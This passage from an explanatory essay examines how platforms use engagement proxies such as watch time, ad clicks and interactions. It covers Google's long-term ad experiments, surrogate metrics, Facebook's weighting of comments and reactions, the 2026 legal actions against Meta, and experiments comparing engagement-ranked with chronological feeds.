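This is strong evidence that recommendations in 2021 and 2022 were not pushing heavy partisans towards greater extremes. It is weaker evidence of how those people became partisan, because years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the choices that the study treats as their own preferences. YouTube had also changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so the study did not test the system that Chaslot criticised.

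Experiments have found that video recommendations have little effect on people's opinions, at least over short periods. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Recommending one-sided or increasingly extreme sequences of videos had limited effects on participants' political views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is long enough to test the effect of one evening's viewing but not of years of it.

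A longer study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, found a correlation between people's views becoming more extreme and the language in the videos they watched. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action for causes they believed in. They then compared a year of viewing by 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with viewing by 286 whose answers had changed little. Language expressing grievance was 13 per cent more common in the videos the first group watched, and angry language was 6.8 per cent more common.

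The difference may reflect what these people were looking for. Their exposure to angry language also fell by 31 per cent between the first and last quarters of the year, which one would not expect if increasingly angry videos were driving the change. Because Chandio and Nithyanand classified people by the larger of two changes in survey answers, some of the 52 probably qualified by chance. From the timing, the two researchers concluded that what channels produced mostly led what people watched, although angry viewing in the more extreme group also seemed to influence what channels made.

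These studies weaken the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise large numbers of people, at least for the period since 2019. But none of them compares a recommender trained on watch time with one trained on something else, so they don't show how much harm the choice of watch time did before 2019.

### How people learn to ignore advertisements

Changes in political views are slow and have many causes. Researchers in Google's search-advertising group studied a simpler change, in which people who see many poor advertisements learn to skip them. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O’Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness, and uses ads sightedness for the reverse, when good advertisements make people more willing to click.

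Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break down advertising revenue in a way that shows why this matters. Adapted to a search engine, their formula is

revenue = searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

When an A/B test adds advertisements to a search page, ads per search rise on the first day, but clicks per ad take weeks to fall. Suppose the extra advertisements raise revenue by 6 per cent at once, and people then learn to ignore them until clicks per ad have fallen by 8 per cent. Revenue ends 2.5 per cent below its old level (1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975).

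Google's researchers found that this kind of learning roughly follows an exponential curve, fast at first and then slower. If the share of learning still to come after t days is proportional to e^(−t/40), the example develops as follows.

| Day | Change in clicks per ad from learning | Revenue compared with the old page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +6.0% |
| 14 | −2.4% | +3.5% |
| 49 | −5.6% | 0.0% |
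| 90 | −7.2% | −1.6% |
| Eventually | −8.0% | −2.5% |

A company that ended the test after two weeks would adopt the new page and lose money.

Running the test for longer is not enough. In their summary of the research, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that the immediate effect of a change varies over time. The season or an update elsewhere in the system can alter it by more than the learning effect. If the new page's advantage shrinks from 6 per cent to 3 per cent in December, people may have learned to ignore the advertisements, or the extra advertisements may be worth less at Christmas. The researchers tried to correct for such shifts with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

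They solved the problem by showing both groups the same page for a while after the test, which they called a post-period. Any difference in behaviour that remains must then come from what the groups saw earlier. In the example, if the test ended on day 90 and both groups returned to the old page, the group that had seen more advertisements would at first click on each one 7.2 per cent less often. A similar comparison before the test checks that the two groups started out alike.

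A post-period gives results only after the test ends, which can take months. To track users' learning during the test, the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first. Google identified users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day the second experiment drew a new random set of cookies from a large pool and gave them the new page for that day only. Those users saw the old page on almost every other day, so they had little chance to get used to the new one. Suppose the users drawn on day 90 click on 2.00 per cent of the advertisements, while users who have seen the new page for 90 days click on 1.86 per cent. Both groups see the same page on the same day, so neither Christmas nor a system update can explain the gap.

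| Comparison | First group: earlier page, page today | Second group: earlier page, page today | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | New, new | Old, old | Immediate effect and learning together |
| Post-period | New, old | Old, old | Learning |
| Daily re-randomised users | New, new | Old, new | Learning |

Both designs depend on recognising the same users for months. People who delete their cookies drop out, and those who remain may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues think this cannot explain their results, partly because ad quality reliably predicted which way behaviour would change. There is no obvious reason why ad quality should predict who keeps their cookies.

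They used the long studies to build models that forecast the eventual change in behaviour from early measurements. Each study lasted about three months and supplied a single data point, so the company had very little data to build them with. The models could predict the response to many changes in the advertising system, but did much worse with changes to page design.

In 2011 Google acted on the research by changing the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction benefited both users and the business, although a short test would have shown a loss of revenue.

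LinkedIn got a different result when Yan and colleagues used the same design to vary the minimum gap between advertisements in the feed from three to nine posts, with six as the normal setting. About a million members kept each setting for roughly three months, and a much larger group saw it only occasionally, with a probability of 0.42 per cent. Members who saw more advertisements became less likely to click on them, but this learning effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and more advertisements still brought in more revenue. The learning effect had mostly not levelled off after three months, so the final effect may be larger. The error in a short test depends on the product, so a company has to measure it.

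### A year of fewer notifications

In a post that a blogger quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), five Facebook data scientists described an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. These users visited Facebook less at first, so the change failed an ordinary test of usage. But they were also more satisfied, and the team suspected that this would eventually increase usage. It kept the experiment running for a year, during which their usage slowly recovered and finally rose above that of users who got the normal number of notifications.

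The quoted parts of the post give no figures for the initial loss or the final gain. The experiment changed which notifications people received as well as how many. Facebook sent the ones it considered most relevant, such as those it predicted users would give the top mark in a survey. Part of the benefit may have come from choosing better notifications.

Instagram, which belongs to the same company, reduced its notifications by changing how it chose them. An earlier model sent the ones users were most likely to click, which wasted notifications on people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one user clicks on 40 per cent of notifications but opens Instagram every day regardless, while another clicks on 10 per cent and opens it only when reminded. The earlier model would favour the first user, even though only the second needs the reminder. The new model estimated how much each notification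 would change a user's behaviour, and Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

### When a good proxy points the wrong way

Few companies want to wait a year for every decision. The paper *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes the ideal criterion as one built from short-term measures that predict long-term value well. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate, and medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades because patients' survival also takes years to observe.

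Improving a proxy can make the real outcome worse, even when the two are strongly correlated. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress such beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse.

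It can happen because the treatment also affects the goal other than through the proxy, as the heart drugs evidently did. It can also happen through what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure, as when videos that start automatically add minutes of viewing but no enjoyment. It can happen even when the proxy does affect the goal and the treatment acts only through the proxy, if people respond differently from one another. Suppose a video site with 100 viewers changes its recommendations.

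| Viewers | Minutes before | Minutes after | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 casual viewers | 30 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 devoted viewers | 50 | 40 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 38 | 40 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Before the change, people who watched longer were more satisfied. Every extra ten minutes of viewing raises a devoted viewer's satisfaction by one point and leaves a casual viewer's unchanged. After the change, average watch time rises but average satisfaction falls, because casual viewers watch more and devoted viewers watch less.

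In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. Once we know a person's value on the proxy, knowing which treatment they received must tell us nothing more about the goal. With Z for the treatment, S for the proxy and Y for the goal, this means

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The treatment must also affect the proxy, and the proxy must be informative about the goal. If the criterion holds and higher values of the proxy go with better results, a treatment that shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards cannot make average results worse. The heart drugs do not meet the criterion, because patients on the drugs were in more danger than patients with the same heartbeat on a placebo. Few proxies are likely to meet the criterion exactly, and nobody can check whether a proxy does without measuring the goal.

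A single measure such as watch time is unlikely to capture every way a change affects people. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, therefore proposed combining many short-term measures to predict long-term results. A researcher first fits a model to records of people whose short-term measures and long-term results are both known. The researcher then runs a short experiment and uses the model to predict the long-term result for each participant. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the people who received the change and those who did not. In a job-training experiment in California, this method could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data.

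The main assumption, which applies Prentice's condition to the whole set of measures, is that the treatment affects the long-term result only in ways that the short-term measures capture. The relationship between those measures and the result must also be the same in the old records as in the experiment. The assumption fails for the video site, whose old records link 30 minutes of viewing with a satisfaction of 5, and 50 minutes with 9. A straight line between these points predicts 7 for anyone who watches for 40 minutes. The index rises from 6.6 to 7.0, while true satisfaction falls to 6.2. If the records also identified devoted viewers and covered days when they watched less, the model could predict satisfaction correctly.

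Google's advertising models avoid part of this difficulty because they are based on past experiments, which show whether changes that improved the short-term measures also improved users' behaviour months later. This is closer to what a company needs to know than whether satisfied users click more, but it requires many long experiments, and a new kind of change may not have the same effects as earlier ones.

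Long-term results can also be hard to detect, even after a company has waited for them. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, wanted people to return to a Google service more often. Return visits are infrequent and only weakly connected to any one recommendation, so the researchers looked for surrogates that a recommender could learn from more easily.

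Netflix has published one of the larger checks on how well surrogates guide decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix A/B tests with the effects measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive if most changes had no detectable effect, because the forecasts could then agree just by finding no effect either. The forecasts identified roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the changes that the 63-day results would have favoured. This was also a fairly easy test, because the forecasts used early readings of the same measure they were predicting. Forecasting satisfaction a year later from a fortnight of watch time would be much harder.

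## Facebook's ranking by interactions, 2018–2026

Facebook looked for a proxy for its users' well-being, while YouTube and Google looked for proxies that would hold up over a longer period. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others.

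In 2014 Facebook began using comments and shares to identify articles that disappointed the people who clicked on them. In 2018 it changed the feed to maximise comments and shares. Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts, and Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would also give priority to posts it expected to start conversations.

Facebook said less in public about its other reason, which was that people were becoming less active on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using the site. Several teams studied the decline, but a data scientist wrote in 2020 that they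 "never really figured out why metrics declined". The article is based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied and disclosed in 2021.

Like watch time at YouTube, interactions therefore stood for two goals at once, users' well-being and the health of the business.

### How an argument outscores a popular post

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. These are the main values that Hagey and Horwitz found in the documents.

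| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without any added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To rank a feed, its software predicted how likely a user was to respond to each post in each way. In simplified form, the score was

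score = sum over all actions of (points for the action × predicted chance of the action)

The actual formula had many more terms. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the same disclosures, reports that the predictions could draw on more than 10,000 signals.

Suppose one person posts a photograph of her garden, another writes that cyclists cause most of the accidents in town, and Facebook shows each post to 1,000 people. The figures below are invented and leave out the multipliers.

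| Per 1,000 showings | Points each | Garden photograph | Post about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" | 20 "angry" |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Reshares with added text | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| All interactions | | 112 | 60 |
| Total points | | 210 | 720 |

The photograph gets nearly twice as many interactions, but the post about cyclists scores more than three times as many points. Most of the difference comes from the comments. Facebook gave comments a high weight because writing one takes more effort than tapping a button, and effort is a fair sign that someone cares about a post, though not that they are glad to have seen it. A comment that calls the post a disgrace gets the same 30 points as one that thanks its author, and the 15 comments might come from three people insulting one another.

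According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook also tended to set very high weights on new features that it hoped users would adopt. Live video could be weighted up to 600 times, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast, according to an internal document. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop was worth 15 likes, and users posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

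By Facebook's own measures, the new ranking did roughly what the company had hoped. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Higher interaction counts were therefore a poor guide to what users thought of their feeds, though the surveys can't show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the new ranking.

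### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people who attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. Videos about the news and articles about animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

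Facebook told news publishers in a 2018 webinar that its new rules treated a share as a meaningful interaction with a high weight, according to unofficial notes titled *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*.

Political parties reported similar effects. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent, and that the team attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

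These reports come from interested parties. Peretti's company lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own nasty campaign. The 80 per cent figure is the Polish team's own estimate, and Hagey and Horwitz describe no comparison with parties unaffected by the change. They also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, before the new ranking, so the firm's figure is weak evidence about Facebook's part in the rise.

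The testimony is stronger evidence about incentives, because publishers and parties watch closely which of their posts spread, and people in several countries with little else in common said they had learned the same lesson. Facebook's data scientists believed them, and wrote in a memo that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Publishers had already used clickbait to adapt to a ranking, but Facebook chose interactions at least partly for its users' benefit and had research to support the choice. At best, that research described how people interacted before publishers had a reason to provoke them. Once comments helped a post reach more people, publishers could provoke comments that involved none of the closeness between friends that had made interaction seem valuable. Facebook's good intentions did not prevent this, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call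 an adversarial failure.

### Predicted reshares

Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

The researchers later concentrated on a part of the formula they called downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). It raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Suppose each of the five reshares of the post about cyclists reaches 200 people. If those 1,000 people behave like the first 1,000, they add another 720 points and another five reshares, and the chain continues. The garden photograph, which nobody reshares, stays at 210 points. Counting predicted interactions therefore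 widens the gap that comments have already created between the two posts.

People may prefer to reshare shocking claims, so a high share of false posts among reshares doesn't prove that the formula spread them. Facebook's tests give better evidence. When the company reduced the weight of downstream predictions for civic and health information, less false content spread, and it made that change for both topics in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the effect was. Later that year, around the American election, academics working with the company tested removing reshares from people's feeds.

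Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was now judging fixes by the same interactions it was optimising for, as YouTube had done with watch time, so it could reject a change that removed arguments and false stories even if the change improved the feed.

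In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### The falling price of an angry reaction

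Facebook introduced its angry-face button in 2016, along with "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad". From 2017, its ranking counted each of these five reactions as five likes. An employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Users had no reason to suspect that the angry button promoted what they disliked. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use it to show disapproval, according to Merrill and Oremus, though clicking it made similar posts appear more often in the feed.

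In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction to that of four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims. Staff proposed a lower weight for anger than for love, but managers hesitated to treat some emotions as worth less than others and rejected the plan. In 2020, after research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half likes. That September it cut the weight of anger to zero and raised love and sad to two likes.

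The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the newspapers had made too much of the angry button, since people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The totals in a 2020 document support this. Each week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each "angry" or "love" and one for each "like", that would be about 2 billion points for anger, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. But the feed compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried Facebook's researchers, so they could still decide which of two posts came first despite their small total.

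In the invented example, if comments and reshares keep their value, the new weights reduce the post about cyclists from 720 points to 620 and the garden photograph from 210 to 180. The post about cyclists still ranks well above the photograph. On these figures, the heavy weight on comments mattered far more than the angry button, which attracted the headlines.

Even so, Facebook's data scientists found that after the company stopped giving weight to angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus infer that there was no trade-off. They may be right, but they report no figures, and Facebook adjusted other signals in the same effort, for example by no longer counting single-character comments. The benefit may have come from the whole set of changes.

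Facebook also tried to correct the ranking afterwards by halving the scores of posts that its software judged harmful. A typical post scored a few hundred points, so halving usually pushed it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Facebook defended the metric, which a spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said was meant to favour conversations between family and friends. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded anger and falsehood on Facebook itself. Backstrom addressed that claim more directly, saying that people will find ways to exploit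 any optimisation and that Facebook employed a team to track them down.

### Courts and regulators

Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in October 2021. In 2026 it lost several cases in American courts, and European regulators accused it of breaking the law. Most of these decisions concern design features or public statements rather than the interactions metric. One reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. To avoid this obstacle, lawyers for young users have challenged the design of the apps.

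In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation. It added $3 million in punitive damages because it decided that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, as The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* reports.

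In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would also appeal. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The case was about features that keep people scrolling and watching, and the verdict does not settle whether ranking posts by comments or reshares is negligent.

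A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers. Meta settled with both in October, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Thousands of similar cases are pending. An earlier settlement in August, worth up to $18 billion, ended a trial that American states had brought over teenage addiction. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the August settlement covers nearly all states and territories except New Mexico and Florida, and requires stronger protection for children on Facebook and Instagram. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether the states' claims were true.

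In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had misled users about young people's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for a teenage mental health fund and ordered protective measures, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal against the jury's verdict.

The other New Mexico case produced the largest penalty, $25 billion, but has the least to do with ranking. It arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. A jury found in September that Facebook had made deceptive statements, chiefly about privacy. KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) reports that jurors did not accept that the company had lied about removing harmful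 content, the claim closest to what people see in their feeds. The judge set the penalty on 21 October. Meta says it will win on appeal. In *'No corporation is too powerful'*, Hendricks (2026) quotes the state's attorney general as saying the appeal could take three or four years.

The European Union has come closest to challenging the metric itself. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, published preliminary findings that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission also said Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, as The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*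 reports.

The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations less "engagement-oriented", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook and Instagram told to dismantle addictive design features* (2026). The last demand concerns what the recommender optimises. However, the alleged breach is that Meta failed to assess and limit the risks to users' health, and the Commission has not found that ranking by engagement is itself unlawful.

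Meta disputes the findings and points to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. The Commission replies that young users can easily dismiss the time reminders, and that parents need time and technical skill to use the controls. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

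## Experiments on feeds ranked for engagement, 2020–2026

In demanding less "engagement-oriented" recommendations, the European Commission assumes that users would be better off with them. That depends on how well a company can infer what people value from their clicks, comments and return visits.

### What a return visit reveals

One argument for engagement ranking is that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want. People can't easily say in advance which posts they will enjoy, but a service can observe what they choose, and people who dislike the result can leave. Tom Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that engagement ranking consistently outperforms chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, in experiments. People with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on the service and are more likely to keep coming back (retention).

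*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on feed ranking from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3 per cent less time on the site, and their use was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and years later they were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. People with long experience of such companies write in Lawfare that, to last, a business has to offer more than engagement, including connections people enjoy.

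The opposing answer is that clicks record impulses. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that careless ranking can favour the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today. People may also stay with a service they dislike because others stay. If a football club announces its matches only on Facebook, parents have to keep opening it however bad the feed becomes. Even if they would all prefer another service, none of them gains by moving alone.

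Friends and clubs can keep people on a platform, but they don't explain why people return more often with one ranking than with another, because both groups in an experiment have them. People who return more often to the engagement-ranked feed either like it better or find it harder to put down. Counting return visits can't show which is true, so researchers have to ask users what they think of the posts.

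### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

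A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The chronological tweets served as a baseline, so if the ranked tweets were angrier, the reason could not simply be that the participant followed angry people.

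Engagement ranking had the following effects, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, as the reader judged it | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to a political out-group, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Participants' politics may have biased their judgement of the tweets, so the researchers asked GPT-4, an AI model made by OpenAI, the same questions about the tweets' authors and got similar results.

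Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but on politics the ranking worked modestly against their wishes. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because a company that tests its rankings for retention should end up favouring posts that make people feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

As with Facebook's 2014 survey about headlines, some participants may have given the answer that sounded respectable. But that doesn't easily explain why the same people preferred the ranked tweets overall.

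The researchers next tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They built a timeline from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked timeline, and participants felt happier.

However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before, and the new timeline did not clearly improve how readers felt about the other side. Readers had asked for less hostility towards themselves, and a ranking that gave them what they asked for might show them less from people they disagree with.

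A small change to how the method broke ties avoided much of this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. If a participant wants to see 14 of the 20, the new timeline shows ten of those 14, picked at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, which still respected users' wishes, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

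The audit has several limits. About half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and the researchers saw their feeds at only one moment. The researchers could measure how a tweet made someone feel about opponents just after reading it, but not whether the feeling lasted.

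### The 2020 election experiments

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had already looked for lasting effects in a much larger project, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they gave some users chronological feeds for three months and left the others with the normal ranking. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news item from Princeton SPIA, at Guess's university. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

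People with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in its summary of the project, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), that participants with the normal ranking spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the normal ranking (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Cunningham and colleagues put the fall at 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

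Posts with uncivil content, about 3.2 per cent of the average Facebook feed, fell by 43 per cent. Posts from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 68.8 per cent. Political content rose by 15.2 per cent, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

The researchers detected no significant change in people's political knowledge, in how far apart their opinions on issues were, or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Two related experiments on Facebook also left attitudes unchanged. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, and the other removed reshares, which Facebook's staff had blamed for spreading falsehoods. Without reshares, people saw 30.6 per cent less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also learned less about the news, because most reshared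 news came from trustworthy sources.

Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and people get political information elsewhere too. Changing one person's feed also doesn't change what publishers and parties write for everybody else's, so a chronological feed in such an experiment still contains posts designed to do well under engagement ranking.

### The dispute over the timing

Meta changed its ranking while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 temporary emergency changes, called "break-glass" measures, around the election to counter false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using separate data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about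 24 per cent after the election. They worried that readers would attribute the effects of the emergency measures to Facebook's ordinary ranking.

Few of these measures have been described publicly. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes a leaked memo that he helped to write for the congressional investigation of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The memo covers 12 of the 63 measures. Some demoted a post in proportion to the confidence score that Facebook's software gave it for hate speech or incitement. Others demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, or news publishers with low quality ratings. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November 2020 and several others in December, then brought them back after the attack.

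A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could account for nearly half of the difference Guess and colleagues found between the feeds. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the measures had cut the normal feed's number by 24 per cent, it would otherwise have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, which is still below 100. The calculation assumes that the measures applied throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. It also treats the two teams' definitions of untrustworthy content as equivalent, although they differed.

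According to Jackson, the study's researchers stand by their methods and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They also acknowledged in the original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the comparison system changed partway through the study. A milder normal feed could also have hidden an effect on attitudes.

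The experiment could not have isolated the effect of engagement ranking even without the emergency. Cunningham and colleagues note that Facebook's normal ranking already included measures of quality alongside predicted engagement, which is one reason the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts.

### Switching the algorithm on

Everyone in the 2020 experiments already had an algorithmic feed, so those experiments could test only the effect of removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X (called Twitter until July 2023) and tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter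 had used the chronological feed before the experiment.

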